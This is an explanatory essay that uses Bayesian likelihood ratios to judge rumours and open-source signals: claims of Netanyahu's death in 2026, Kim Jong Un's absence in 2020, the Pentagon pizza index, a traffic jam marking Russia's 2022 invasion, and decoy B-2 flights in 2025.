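To combine the true signals, an investigator first needs a base rate. False reports about Netanyahu's health are common. Cercone (2024), in *Social media posts spread false claims about Benjamin Netanyahu’s health*, traced an image from one such report to similar claims in 2023. Tasnim had hinted at his death on 2 March, a week before its list. Lead Stories found that in October 2026 people shared footage of a 2013 attack on a Bulgarian politician as an attack on Netanyahu. But one country's leader had already been killed in this war, so the possibility was not absurd. The calculation below starts from a probability of 1 in 1,000 that he was dead. That figure and all those in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

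| Signal | Chance of seeing it if he was dead | Chance of seeing it if he was alive | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The envoys call off their visit | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| A television crew films a US cabinet member being summoned by the president | 2% | 1% | 2 |
| Almost no footage of him from outside his own office | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Reports of tighter security at his home | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
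| He is absent from Katz's meeting with the generals | 100% | nearly 100% | about 1 |

Witkoff's other travel plans are the best guide to the first row. He postponed visits to Israel twice within about a week in early 2025. The first postponement was because of diplomacy over Ukraine, according to JNS, and US officials also cited scheduling difficulties for the second, according to The Jewish Press (2025). In April 2026 Trump called off a trip to Pakistan by the same two envoys, complaining of "too much time wasted on traveling" (Ahmed, Magdy and Gambrell, 2026, *Trump calls off sending Witkoff and Kushner to Pakistan*). A dispute between allies over oil targets would be enough reason to postpone another trip.

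Soaring oil prices and Iran's attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, both noted in Mediaite's *Trump Aide Crashes Bessent Interview To Bring Him to Situation Room*, are also an obvious possible explanation for Bessent's summons. A president would be likelier to need the treasury secretary for those than for the death of a foreign leader. Bessent's expression adds very little evidence, because people read faces poorly.

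The lack of footage from outside Netanyahu's office deserves the highest likelihood ratio, because nobody else could film him if he were dead. But a living prime minister may also avoid outside cameras during a missile war. *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026) reports that he had visited at least two towns hit by missiles, a hospital, a port and military bases, with little or no media access. His office distributed the videos. He rarely gave interviews to the Israeli press even in peacetime, and he had also used a video link for a press conference during the war of June 2025.

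The likelihood ratio assigned to the security evidence is generous. The threat of Iranian drones was a good reason to protect Netanyahu if he was alive, but if he was dead, guarding his home would only help hide his death.

When the government's plane flew to Berlin on 28 February, only the crew was on board, according to DW, which found that the plane had also left Israel for safety in earlier conflicts. The people who spread the rumor had overlooked this ordinary precaution too, and TikTok users concluded that Netanyahu had fled.

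The four ratios greater than 1 multiply to 2 × 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. By Bayes' rule, odds of 1 to 999 become 18 to 999, a probability of about 1.8%. Anyone who mistook Katz's session for a cabinet meeting and gave the absence a ratio of 2 would have reached 3.5%, still far from the certainty of the posts.

Even 1.8% is too high, because the signals do not all point to the same date of death. The cancelled visit and the missing videos suggest that Netanyahu died by 9 March, while Bessent's summons suggests that Washington learned of a death on 12 March. If he had died by 9 March, the summons three days later would be hardly more likely than if he were alive, so its likelihood ratio of 2 should be dropped, which lowers the probability to 0.9%. If he died on 12 March, only the summons counts as evidence, and the probability is about 0.2%. Oil may also explain both the cancelled visit and the summons,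 in which case the two signals are not independent.

### What a death would have set off

These figures do not yet account for the absence of events that Netanyahu's death would have caused. Israel would have needed an acting prime minister during a war and in an election year, and ministers and generals would have had to take orders from someone else. Katz told the generals on 11 March that Trump and Netanyahu "talk and coordinate every day", according to ch10.co.il's *Katz*. Netanyahu said much the same the next day, as Lubell and Ayyub (2026) reported in *Netanyahu threatens Iran’s new supreme leader, defends joint assault with US*. Both men had a motive to say so whatever the truth, but a cover-up would also have required Trump's administration to go along with the story, and Witkoff to talk publicly about flying in to coordinate with a government that had no leader.

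Iran's behavior is stronger evidence because Iran had the opposite interest. Killing Netanyahu would have been its greatest success of the war. On 15 March the Revolutionary Guards vowed to pursue and kill him "if he is still alive", according to L'Orient Today. International Business Times reports that they had earlier declared Israel leaderless after a precision strike. If they did, they were hedging by 15 March. The Guards might have claimed to have killed him without knowing whether they had, so such a claim would have been weak evidence. Their failure to make it clearly in two weeks when it would have helped them counts for more.

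There was no independent reporting of a death either. The Jerusalem Post mentions that on 2 March China's Xinhua agency spoke to people living near Netanyahu's office, who saw no sign of the missile strike that Iran claimed. Israel's military censor might have kept Israeli newspapers from reporting a death for a time, but foreign governments and newsrooms had their own sources.

Suppose that a government could hide a death this completely, for this long, in one case out of twenty. If Netanyahu was alive, the absence of all these traces was nearly certain. The silence then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05:

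18/999 × 0.05 = 0.9/999, or about 0.09%

The probability is now below the starting estimate of 1 in 1,000, because the missing consequences more than cancelled the four suspicious signals. A starting estimate of 1 in 100 would have risen to 15% after the four signals and fallen to 0.9% after the missing consequences were taken into account.

The calculation uses one ratio for the whole silence because a successful cover-up would explain the lack of an acting prime minister, of any reaction from allies and of any news report. Multiplying a separate ratio for each would count the same cover-up three times. The ratio also changes with time. A death on 8 March might still have been secret on 9 March, when Tasnim published its list, so the silence was then only weak evidence that Netanyahu was alive. By 17 March, officials would have had to keep the death secret through more than a week of worldwide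 attention.

### How proofs of life fed the suspicion

On 15 March Netanyahu's office posted a video of him buying coffee at the Sataf café on the outskirts of Jerusalem. He joked about the rumor and held up both hands to show that each had five fingers. Viewers objected that the coffee should have spilled, that his pocket seemed to jump and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. The next day's video showed him greeting people outdoors, and skeptics noticed a ring that disappeared from his finger in some frames. On 17 March he appeared with Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador, who said that Trump had asked him to check that Netanyahu was okay.

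On 9 March the doubters had taken a lack of videos as a sign of death, and a week later they took the videos themselves as one. Each video gave them more material. A minute of video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 still images, and compression blurs edges and smears small objects even in genuine recordings. With thousands of people searching those frames, someone was almost certain to find an oddity, as with the governor's forty routines, so finding one was almost no evidence of a fake. Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies war footage, told Chowdhury that people whose evidence had been refuted moved on to the next item without reconsidering the rest.

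Grok, the chatbot built into X, made this worse by repeating the doubts as findings. On 13 March it told a user that the six-fingered hand was "a classic AI artifact". It also called the café video a deepfake and, when a user pressed it, replied that it was "100 per cent sure". We Got This Covered quotes its reasons: no one had reported such an event, and a post sharing the video described it as the work of unreleased AI. The first reason would apply to many genuine events in the hours after they happened. The second was a user's caption, so the user's doubt and Grok's verdict were a single piece of evidence, but users then cited the verdict as independent confirmation. A Community Note, which X users write to add context to posts, also called the outdoor video fake, citing the vanishing ring.

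Grok was sometimes right. International Business Times' *The Sixth Finger Theory* (2026) records that it correctly told users the screenshot of the deleted statement was a forgery. NDTV found that Grok called the meeting in the Huckabee video satirical AI-generated content in one reply and "authentic, real-world footage" in another. Huckabee responded to the first reply by saying that he had been there.

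Earlier evidence gave reason to distrust such answers. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined 312 of Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of a damaged airport and found that Grok sometimes changed its position within a minute. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* reports that during the 2026 war Grok also called an AI-generated video of falling missiles real. Because Grok has called real videos fake, fake videos real, and the same video both, its verdict has a likelihood ratio near 1, however certain the wording.

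Dedicated detection tools did better, but their results differed. Farid's company GetReal Security found no sign of AI in the café video's picture or sound. Two computer scientists at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analyzed Netanyahu's videos, though they established that the date on the café's screen was in 2026. WITNESS sent the café video to three expert teams, none of which found significant evidence of manipulation. Some of their tools had flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought the phone's portrait mode had probably caused the blurred background and smooth skin.

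Someone looking for a reason to doubt the video could still quote only the flags. If five tools each wrongly flag a hypothetical 10% of genuine videos, and their errors are independent, about 41% of genuine videos will get at least one false flag (1 − 0.9⁵). A single flag from a large set of tools is therefore weak evidence that a video is fake. The WITNESS teams looked for the cause of each flag, so they could tell whether a jacket had triggered it because of its contrast or because it was AI-generated.

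### Evidence from outside the prime minister's office

The café video alone could not prove much to anyone who thought Netanyahu's staff were hiding his death, because they would have had every reason to fake it. If staff in that position would release a convincing fake in half of all cover-ups, the video at most doubles the odds that he was alive.

Lubell and Elwelly dated the visit from several videos and photographs that the café itself had published on the same day. A forger in the prime minister's office would have needed the café's cooperation, or control of its account, as well as a consistent set of pictures from other cameras. If that happened in one cover-up in a hundred, the limit would rise from 2 to 100. Both figures are again invented.

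Reuters also matched the café's interior to file images, and Tuquero matched its beams and shelves to a video that a design studio had posted in September 2025. As with the Tajrish clip, a match with public pictures confirms the place but not that the recording is genuine, so it is weaker evidence than the café's photographs that Netanyahu was there in March. NDTV's *Ground Report* shows that the channel's reporter visited the café two days after Netanyahu did and found it open and operating normally.

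Huckabee was another witness and had his own reputation at stake, but he represented Netanyahu's closest ally and could in principle have joined a cover-up. Foreign journalists had less reason to join one. On 19 March Netanyahu told them at a second press conference, "I'm alive, and you're all witnesses", as NDTV (2026) reported. A Reuters photographer, Ronen Zvulun, took pictures of him there for other news organizations to use, one of which appears in Rediff's *I want to say I am alive* (2026). Anyone who still believed the rumor had to suppose that a café, an American ambassador and an international news agency were all part of the conspiracy. Iran, which would have gained most from exposing it, had still produced no evidence of a death.

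## Kim Jong Un's disappearance, April 2020

The Netanyahu example used invented likelihood ratios because nobody had counted how often American envoys postpone visits when Israel's prime minister is well. Six years earlier, in April 2020, an analyst had real data to work with when Kim Jong Un, the ruler of North Korea, was out of public view for 20 days. While news organizations passed on reports that Kim was gravely ill, the analyst compared the movements of Kim's leisure boats with years of his known travels.

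### From a missed ceremony to reports of death

Kim chaired a meeting of the ruling party's Political Bureau on 11 April. He then missed the annual visit to the family mausoleum on 15 April, the birthday of his grandfather Kim Il Sung, the country's founder. It was the first time he had missed the visit since taking power. About five days later, Daily NK, an online newspaper in Seoul, reported that he had undergone a cardiovascular procedure on 12 April. Daily NK's source was an informant inside North Korea, according to the Washington Examiner's *North Korean leader Kim Jong Un reportedly in ‘grave danger’ after surgery* (2020).

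CNN then reported that the United States was "monitoring intelligence" that Kim was in grave danger. The version carried by WHDH, a Boston television station, attributes the claim of danger to one US official and cites a second who thought the concerns were credible but their severity was hard to assess. Governments often monitor intelligence that turns out to be wrong, so CNN's report could have been true even if Kim was well.

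Jacobs and Kang (2020) reported in *Markets drop after reports that North Korean leader Kim Jong Un’s health* that unnamed US officials said Kim was in critical condition after surgery, although the administration was unsure of his current state. An NBC correspondent tweeted that two US officials had called him brain dead, then deleted the tweet. 洪 (2020) reported for DW's Chinese service that Thae Yong-ho, a former North Korean diplomat newly elected to South Korea's parliament, told CNN on 27 April that he could not confirm the surgery but was sure that Kim could not stand up or walk.

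By then Kim was rumored to have died from a heart attack, failed surgery or an exploding missile, or to be strolling around Wonsan, a resort on the east coast. In *What Did We Learn From Kim Jong-un's Absence?*, Klingner (2020) argues that so many conflicting stories should have made journalists doubt their sources. Several of the stories relied on anonymous US officials, and readers could not tell whether those officials had seen several pieces of intelligence or only one. But in *Satellite imagery finds likely Kim train amid health rumors*, Hyung-Jin Kim (2020) reports that another official told the Associated Press that Washington still regarded the rumors as "speculation". The same article quotes Danny Russel, a former US official, who had received multiple intelligence reports of accidents, illnesses and assassination attempts involving North Korean leaders who later reappeared.

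Kim Jong Un reappeared on 1 May, when he cut the ribbon at a new fertilizer factory in Sunchon. The pictures came from state media, but he has since met foreign leaders in person, including Vladimir Putin. His return refuted the reports of death and brain death and made Thae's claim very hard to believe. It did not rule out a minor procedure, and the reason for his absence remains unknown.

### How unusual the absence was

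The Asan Forum's *Kim Jong-un's Recent Absence* compares the 20-day absence with the gaps between Kim's 1,114 public appearances since January 2012. About 88% of the appearances came within five days of the previous one, and only 14 followed a gap of 16 days or more, so the absence was rare for the period as a whole. It was ordinary by Kim's recent habits, however, because 11 of those 14 gaps ended after the start of February 2018, and two earlier gaps in 2020 had lasted 21 and 19 days. Kim had been out of sight for only about nine days when Daily NK published its report.

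The missed ceremony was more surprising, although Kim's perfect attendance from 2012 to 2019 covers only eight occasions. If a healthy Kim had a hypothetical 10% chance of skipping the visit in any year, he would still have had about a 43% chance of attending all eight (0.9⁸). The pandemic also gave him a new reason to stay away. South Korean and US officials thought he might be in Wonsan to avoid the coronavirus, according to *Satellite images of luxury boats further suggest N. Korea's Kim at favored* (Smith, 2020).

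Reporters found other absences suspicious because they did not know what was normal. North Korea had moved its main army holiday from 25 April to February in 2018, and it held no major celebrations on 25 April in 2018 or 2019, but some reporters still expected Kim to appear on that date. South Korean media also wondered why his sister, Kim Yo Jong, was missing, though she had made only one solo public appearance before. People who spread the Netanyahu rumor made a similar mistake about the defense minister's meeting with his generals.

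### A train at a private station

On 25 April, 38 North, a US website that studies North Korea, published satellite pictures of a train about 250 meters long at the Kim family's private station in Wonsan. The train was absent on 15 April and present on 21 and 23 April. 38 North's *Train Spotted at Kim Jong Un’s Wonsan Compound* (2020) cautions that the train's presence did not prove where Kim was or indicate anything about his health, but says it lent weight to reports that he was staying on the east coast. A picture from 29 April again showed a train at the station. *Imagery Shows Train at Kim Jong Un’s Wonsan Compound Again* (2020) says analysts could not tell whether it was Kim's, whether he had arrived on it, or whether it had stayed there since 23 April.

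In April 2010, some observers saw a train in the Chinese border city of Dandong and inferred that Kim's father, Kim Jong Il, was visiting China, but it was an ordinary cargo train. That mistake was less likely at Wonsan, where the private platform is closed to ordinary trains. But Bruce Songhak Chung, a satellite analyst who wrote about these stations for Daily NK, goes too far in calling the 2020 train key evidence that Kim was "still active". Satellite images of the train could not show whether Kim had been aboard or whether he was healthy.

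### What the boat figures count

Few behavioral signals have been checked against past cases. Colin Zwirko of NK Pro, the analysis service of the website NK News, did this for Kim's leisure boats, which are 50 to 80 meters long. He searched years of satellite pictures for occasions when staff had taken the boats out of storage, then looked in state media and NK Pro's own database for evidence that Kim was in the area. The Nation Thailand reports that he could confirm Kim's presence on 14 of 23 such occasions since 2013, and on seven of the eight occasions when the train was at Wonsan.

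NK Pro's article covered a shorter period and first counted 11 confirmed occasions out of 17 since summer 2016. A correction on 14 May changed this to 13 of 16 since April 2017, according to NK News' *Recent moves by Kim Jong Un’s luxury boats suggest leader may be*. The correction also changed how often the boats and Kim had recently coincided, from "every one" of about six instances to seven of eight. The share of confirmed occasions is 61%, 65% or 81%, depending on the starting date and the version of the data.

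NK Pro's 16 occasions are outings of the boats, not visits by Kim. Kwon's *US NK News "Kim Jong-un's leisure boat spotted near Wonsan"* mistakenly reversed the figure, reporting that Kim had stayed in or near Wonsan 17 times and that the boats had moved during 11 of those stays. NK Pro's figure estimates how often Kim is nearby when the boats are out. It cannot show how often the boats are out when he is nearby, because it leaves out any visit during which they stayed in storage.

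The likelihood ratio requires both that missing figure and the false-alarm rate, which is how often the boats are out when Kim is somewhere else. The false-alarm rate can't be estimated from the thirteen hits alone. The other three outings give a rough upper limit on the number of false alarms, since Kim may have secretly been in Wonsan for some of them. But the rate also depends on how many weeks Kim was elsewhere. Three false alarms in ten such weeks would make the boats a poor signal, while three in 150 would make them a good one.

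The table covers 100 weeks under two assumed false-alarm rates. In both cases the boats are out in 80% of the weeks when Kim is at Wonsan. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | False-alarm rate of 5% | False-alarm rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks Kim spends at Wonsan | 21 | 68 |
| Weeks with Kim there and the boats out | 17 | 54 |
| Weeks Kim spends elsewhere | 79 | 32 |
| Weeks with Kim elsewhere and the boats out | 4 | 13 |
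| Share of weeks with boats out in which Kim is there | 81% | 81% |
| Likelihood ratio of seeing the boats out | 16 | 2 |

Both columns reproduce NK Pro's 81%, but seeing the boats out is strong evidence in one and weak evidence in the other. To choose between them, an investigator needs to know how much time Kim spends at Wonsan. Michael Madden, a specialist on the North Korean leadership, told Smith that Kim has about 13 significant compounds and regularly uses about half of them. That makes 21 weeks in 100 at Wonsan more believable than 68, though it is one of his favorite compounds.

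In an ordinary month, the investigator could use the 81% as the probability that Kim was near his boats. April 2020 was different because, according to some reports, he was recovering from surgery at Hyangsan, in the northwest. Suppose those reports had lowered the probability that he was at Wonsan to 10%. Seeing the boats out would then raise it to 64% with a likelihood ratio of 16, but only to 18% with a ratio of 2.

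There is some direct evidence of false alarms. 38 North's *Kim Jong-un's Wonsan boat at Tae-do in 2017* describes a boat that stayed at an island near Wonsan from 24 May to 30 August 2017. Kim may have left it there for himself, or senior officers may have been using it. If he came to the area just once in those 14 weeks, counting by outing would give one hit, but counting by week would give one hit and up to 13 false alarms. The boats were also active throughout April 2020, including the days around 11 April, when Kim chaired the party meeting and state media showed him inspecting an air force unit in the west.

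A later case suggests why Kim's boats might move without him. Radio Free Asia's *Is Kim Jong Un taking his luxury yacht out for vacation?* (2024) reports that his largest boat was at sea on 27 June 2024, the day before he began leading a four-day party meeting. Analysts suggested that his family was on vacation or that the crew was testing the boat. A family vacation could also explain a train at the private station, so the train and the boats may not be independent evidence.

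Kim reappeared in Sunchon, on the other side of the country from Wonsan, so his return did not confirm that he had been at Wonsan. An analyst who counted April 2020 as a correct prediction because the boats were out and Kim turned out to be alive would be assuming that the boats' presence meant he was at Wonsan, which is the claim being tested.

### Could the train and boats have been decoys?

Thae dismissed the train as evidence, saying North Korea had sent trains to various places before to confuse outside observers. Zwirko accepted that such a trick would undermine his inference. According to The Nation Thailand, he expected the usual pattern to hold "unless the theory of purposefully moving boats around to trick us is true".

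A track record from ordinary months cannot rule out staged signals, because the government has more reason to stage them when it is hiding a crisis. If staff would put the boats out in 40% of cases when Kim was secretly ill elsewhere, the boats would be only twice as likely to appear during a stay at Wonsan as during such an illness (a likelihood ratio of 2), even if they normally appeared during just 5% of his absences.

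The timing of the boats' movements counts against a decoy. Kwon reports that satellites had captured one boat docked at the nearby island by 2 April, and cranes and small vessels moving in the area from that date. This was ten days before the supposed operation and more than two weeks before anyone reported it, so the early movements can hardly have been a response to an emergency. Another boat moved to the villa on 14 April, still before the missed ceremony. The train arrived between 15 and 21 April, when there could have been something to hide, so its timing does not count against a decoy.

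Publishing the analysis may have made later decoys more likely, since North Korean officials can now read which boats analysts follow and what they infer from them. NK News' *New activity at Kim Jong Un’s private beach may signal visit* still calls one of the boats a "solid indicator" of Kim's location. This is true only if his staff still move the boat for his use and not to mislead analysts watching by satellite.

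### Evidence about his health

Proof that Kim was in Wonsan would have contradicted reports that he was in critical condition at Hyangsan, but would not have shown that he was well. Madden said all the compounds are equipped for running the country. A leader might go to a villa by the sea to work, to avoid infection or to recover from an operation.

One report concerned Kim's health more directly. Three sources told Reuters that China had sent a medical team to North Korea that included experts to advise on Kim, according to 洪. The sources were anonymous, outsiders did not know whether the trip concerned Kim's own health, and a medical team had other reasons to travel during a pandemic. A confirmed emergency visit by heart specialists would have been strong evidence of illness.

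State media reported almost daily that Kim had sent letters and diplomatic messages, and some observers took this as a sign that he was alive and working. The Asan Forum tested this inference on earlier cases. On 8 July 1994, the day Kim Il Sung died, the party newspaper printed letters to him from two foreign leaders. On 18 December 2011, the day after Kim Jong Il died, it praised his leadership in the present tense. During Kim Jong Il's absence in 2008, when he is widely believed to have had a stroke, there were five messages in his name, down from 11 in the same period of 2007. But during Kim Jong Un's 40-day absence in 2014, when he had ankle surgery, there were 12, compared with 11 a year earlier. Routine letters therefore have a likelihood ratio near 1, although a sharp drop in their number might be informative.

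The timing of past announcements is more informative. State media announced Kim Il Sung's death the next day and Kim Jong Il's after two days. Hiding a death from mid-April until the end of the month would have meant keeping the secret several times longer than in either case, though two cases are a small sample. As days passed without an announcement, the evidence that Kim Jong Un was alive therefore grew stronger. The silence was almost no evidence that he was healthy, because when his father was absent for 51 days in 2008, the government did not directly answer the rumors about his father's health.

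South Korea's presidential office said that Kim appeared to be handling state affairs normally and that it had seen no suspicious activity, such as an emergency readiness order from the North's army or ruling party. How much the absence of such an order shows depends on whether Seoul would have detected one. South Korea's main spy agency has a mixed record on North Korea, as Hyung-Jin Kim notes, and few outsiders knew of Kim Jong Il's death before the official announcement. Seoul also had a motive to calm the public. Its assessment was still better evidence than the anonymous reports that Kim was dying, because Seoul named a sign that a succession crisis would probably have produced and that South Korean intelligence was watching for.

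## Signs of a coming attack: pizza orders, a traffic jam and decoy bombers

Analysts could only guess whether North Korea had moved Kim's train and boats to mislead them. The United States certainly staged a deceptive movement on 21 June 2025, when it sent bombers west over the Pacific for flight trackers to see while others flew east to bomb Iran. Outsiders sometimes read military activity correctly. In February 2022, students in California noticed the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on Google Maps. The best-known method is to watch how busy the pizzerias near the Pentagon are, but there is very little evidence that it works.

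### Pizza and the Pentagon

The theory that pizza orders can signal a coming attack goes back to Frank Meeks, who owned 43 Domino's outlets in the Washington area when an American-led coalition was about to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Slice of Life* (1991), Meeks said that late-night deliveries to the Pentagon had risen from three to 101 in about a week, and that the White House had ordered 55 pizzas in one night. The White House usually ordered five, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *PIZZA ORDERS RISE WITH WAR TENSION*, and Domino's thought it had found a "nearly infallible barometer of war and peace".

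The demand for 101 pizzas came on the night of 15 January 1991, the United Nations' publicly known deadline for Iraq to withdraw. Meeks linked the demand to the deadline, according to Deseret News. His CIA figures fit the theory less well. The agency ordered a record 21 pizzas on the night before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, but its late-night orders fell after 9 January 1991, as the war approached.

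Meeks also said he had traced the pattern back through the American invasions of Panama and Grenada. Searching for busy nights just before known invasions will miss the busy nights that no invasion followed.

RFE/RL's *Pentagon Pizza Index* gives the usual explanation, that military and intelligence staff work through the night in a crisis and order pizza. But planners can prepare much of an operation during office hours, and staff who work late may not order from outside. The Pentagon has its own food courts, although some vendors may close in the evening, and staff who order out have to meet the driver or wait for a screening center to inspect the food. People can also hide the signal. During the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, White House staff spread their food orders over several restaurants to avoid attention.

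The data have also changed since 1991. Meeks counted pizzas that his drivers took to a known building. Pentagon Pizza Report, an X account active since August 2024, relies on the "popular times" feature of Google Maps. Washingtonian's *Did Busy Pizza Shops Really Predict US Airstrikes on Iran?* (2025) explains that Google estimates the number of phones inside a restaurant from the GPS, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals of users who share their location history, then compares it with a normal day. A softball team celebrating a win would therefore show up more clearly than two drivers taking a hundred pizzas to the Pentagon, who would barely register. Meeks's figures, even if accurate, are not evidence that the signal people follow today is reliable.

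### When the pizzerias filled up

The account's best result came on 12 June 2025, when it reported a surge at nearly all the pizzerias near the Pentagon about an hour before Israel attacked Iran. The next evening, with the war under way, both nearby Domino's outlets were busy again, but so was the nearest gay bar, which the account expects to empty when Pentagon staff work late. The account called these "conflicting indicators", according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon Pizza Tracker Betrayed Israeli Strike Plans Against Iran* (2025).

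People also credit the account with foreseeing the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites on 21 June. Washingtonian reported that activity surged at a Papa Johns hours before the bombing. But the post about Papa Johns, quoted in MEAWW's *Surge in pizza orders at Papa Johns near Pentagon*, gives the time as 7:11 p.m. Eastern. General Dan Caine said at a Pentagon briefing that American forces had struck all three sites between 6:40 and 7:05 p.m., according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). The attack had therefore ended six minutes before the time in the post. The post appeared less than an hour before President Trump announced the attack, according to Fox News' *US launches attack against Iranian nuclear sites* (2025), so it looked like a prediction to people who learned of the attack from him.

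When American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, the surge again came after the operation had begun. They reached his compound at 1:01 a.m. Eastern (Fortune, 2026), and the account noted a surge at a pizzeria called Pizzato at 2:04 a.m. (NDTV, 2026). Pentagon staff may have gone out for food during the raid, but a late-night pizzeria may also fill up at two on a Saturday morning because the bars are closing.

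### A test with 648 posts

One analyst tried to test the theory on more than anecdotes, using a script to collect 648 posts from the account's history. Before looking at the data, the analyst chose three American operations: the campaign against the Houthi movement in Yemen from March 2025, the June strike on Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow, and the capture of Maduro. A long gap in the posts made the Yemen campaign impossible to test.

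For the other two, the analyst built two slightly different indices that compared activity at the pizzerias with activity at Freddie's Beach Bar, a gay bar near the Pentagon. Freddie's acted as a control, because a holiday or a warm evening should fill the bar as well as the pizzerias. Neither index rose before Fordow or before the capture of Maduro, and both were low when Maduro was captured. The number of posts jumped before Fordow, but probably only because the account had resumed posting after its long break.

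The test has serious limits. It covers only two events. The account's owner also chose what to post and probably favored unusual evenings, so the indices partly measure the owner's habits. Freddie's may not be a neutral control if Pentagon staff drink there. That should not have hidden a real effect, though, since fuller pizzerias and an emptier bar would both have raised the indices.

Suppose, for illustration, that the indices look unremarkable on 90% of ordinary nights. If the theory is worthless, they will look unremarkable before both operations 81% of the time (0.9²). If the theory is strong and the indices rise before 70% of operations, they will miss both only 9% of the time (0.3²). The two misses then have a likelihood ratio of 0.11 (0.09/0.81), which counts heavily against the strong theory. But if the indices rise before only 30% of operations, they will miss both 49% of the time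 and the ratio is 0.6, which is weak evidence against the theory.

A better test would record Google's figures for every pizzeria every hour and count the surges that no operation followed. There may be many. Marcel Plichta, a researcher at the University of St Andrews, told The Jerusalem Post (2026) that consistent spikes around mealtimes and holidays can look like signs of a crisis. The account's posts of 12, 13 and 21 June all referred to the dinner hour, around 7 p.m.

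### A traffic jam at three in the morning

On 22 February 2022, Steven De La Fuente, a graduate student at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, spotted a Russian armored unit in a satellite radar image. The unit was near Belgorod, a Russian city close to the Ukrainian border. White (2022), a student on the same team, recalls in *The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war* that the vehicles stood in formation just off the highway and that the soldiers were not setting up camp. White then found a TikTok video of the unit on the road.

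The next afternoon another student, John Ford, opened Google Maps to see whether the Russian army was disrupting traffic. A little after 5 p.m. in California, about 3 a.m. in Ukraine, he saw a jam at the unit's exact location. The students hesitated to say publicly that the war had started, but their professor, Jeffrey Lewis, tweeted that someone was "on the move". The team watched the jam creep toward the border.

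Google calculates traffic from the position and speed of Android phones. In VICE's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, Lewis says that the data almost certainly came from civilians whom the Russian column had kept off the road. Many people had assumed that the soldiers had left their phones on.

VICE reports that President Putin announced his "special military operation" hours before the jam, which would make the jam much less useful as a warning, but White puts the announcement about an hour after the jam. White's order is correct, since Russian television broadcast the speech shortly before 6 a.m. Moscow time, and 5 p.m. in California was 4 a.m. in Moscow.

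Lewis told VICE that the team could interpret the jam only because they already knew about the armored unit. An example with invented numbers shows why this mattered. Suppose a given stretch of highway is jammed at that hour on 0.5% of ordinary nights. Without the radar image, nobody would know where along a very long border an invasion might begin, so an invasion might jam this stretch only 2% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Once the team knows that an armored unit is waiting beside the road, an invasion might jam it 50% of the time. The chance of an innocent jam also rises, say to 1%, because the unit might be changing camps, but the ratio is now 50. If the chance of an invasion that night started at 1 in 20, the jam would raise it to 17% without the image and 72% with it.

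Ford also knew where to look because of the image. Without it, someone scanning a thousand similar stretches of highway that night would have found about five jams even if Russia had not invaded, and could have mistaken any of them for a sign of an invasion.

### What the troops could do and what Putin intended

The build-up around Ukraine had been visible for months, and an invasion seemed inevitable to White. Many well-informed people disagreed. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in late January that talk of imminent war was spreading panic. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, conceded in March that the Americans had been right. He said French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options.

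The two camps disagreed mainly about what the troops were for. The build-up showed that Russia could attack, but a bluff would also have required an army that looked ready. The build-up was therefore about as likely under a bluff as under a planned invasion, so its likelihood ratio between the two was close to 1. A bluff also had a precedent, because Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then announced a withdrawal. In December 2021 it had presented NATO with demands, which a threatening army would help to press.

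Those who doubted that Russia would invade based this on their view of its interests. They thought an invasion would go badly and that Putin would see this and hold back. They were largely right that it would go badly, since Russia failed to take Kyiv and lost a great many soldiers, but they wrongly assumed that Putin expected this too.

To tell an invasion from a bluff, an observer needs evidence of something a bluffer would have little reason to do. A bluffing army may have to wait for weeks, so it needs tents and kitchens. In February, the unit near Belgorod was lined up beside a highway without a camp. It could hardly have stayed like that for long, so its formation was better evidence of its intention than the number of its vehicles.

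The traffic jam was even stronger evidence, but it showed the unit leaving only about an hour before Putin's speech, which gave people in Kharkiv little time to act. American officials had intelligence that the public could not see, and President Biden said on 18 February that he was convinced Putin had decided to invade.

### Bombers for the trackers to see

In June 2025, American planners worried that Iran would see a US attack coming. Israel was already bombing Iran, and Trump kept hinting on social media that the United States would join in. The New York Times' *Shifting views and misdirection* (2025) quotes a military official who called the president the "biggest threat to opsec", or operational security.

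The planners had two groups of B-2 stealth bombers leave Missouri at around the same time. One group flew west toward Guam with its transponders on, so that outsiders could follow it. The other, seven aircraft carrying the bombs for Iran, flew east with transponders off and very little radio traffic.

Trackers had good evidence for the westbound flight. Hunterbrook, an investigative news start-up, began with eight tankers that had taken off in formation from Oklahoma. In air traffic control audio, a controller cleared them to refuel a flight called MYTEE21 along a westbound route, and Hunterbrook found that B-2s had used this callsign before. Tankers had also been moving to bases across the Pacific for days, and The War Zone's *B-2 Bombers Head West Across Pacific Amidst Iran Crisis* (2025) reports that an official notice had reserved airspace near Hawaii for refueling.

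From this, trackers concluded that at least six B-2s were heading for Guam, and perhaps on to Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean. The Federation of American Scientists' *Half of Operational B-2 Force Deploys to Diego Garcia* had included a satellite picture of six B-2s parked there during an earlier deployment. The Aviationist's *B-2 Stealth Bombers Depart Whiteman AFB for Andersen AFB, Guam* (2025) observed that social media had made long-range bombing missions much harder to hide. When that article appeared, the bombers bound for Iran had been in the air for more than six hours.

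The War Zone was more careful, stressing that nothing clearly showed whether the westbound B-2s were going to attack. It noted that B-2s had flown directly from Missouri to bomb Yemen the previous October. But by early afternoon Reuters, NBC News and The Wall Street Journal were citing unnamed US officials who said the bombers were going to Guam. Officials also told the Journal that nobody had ordered a strike, although Trump had given the order at about 5 p.m. the day before, according to The New York Times.

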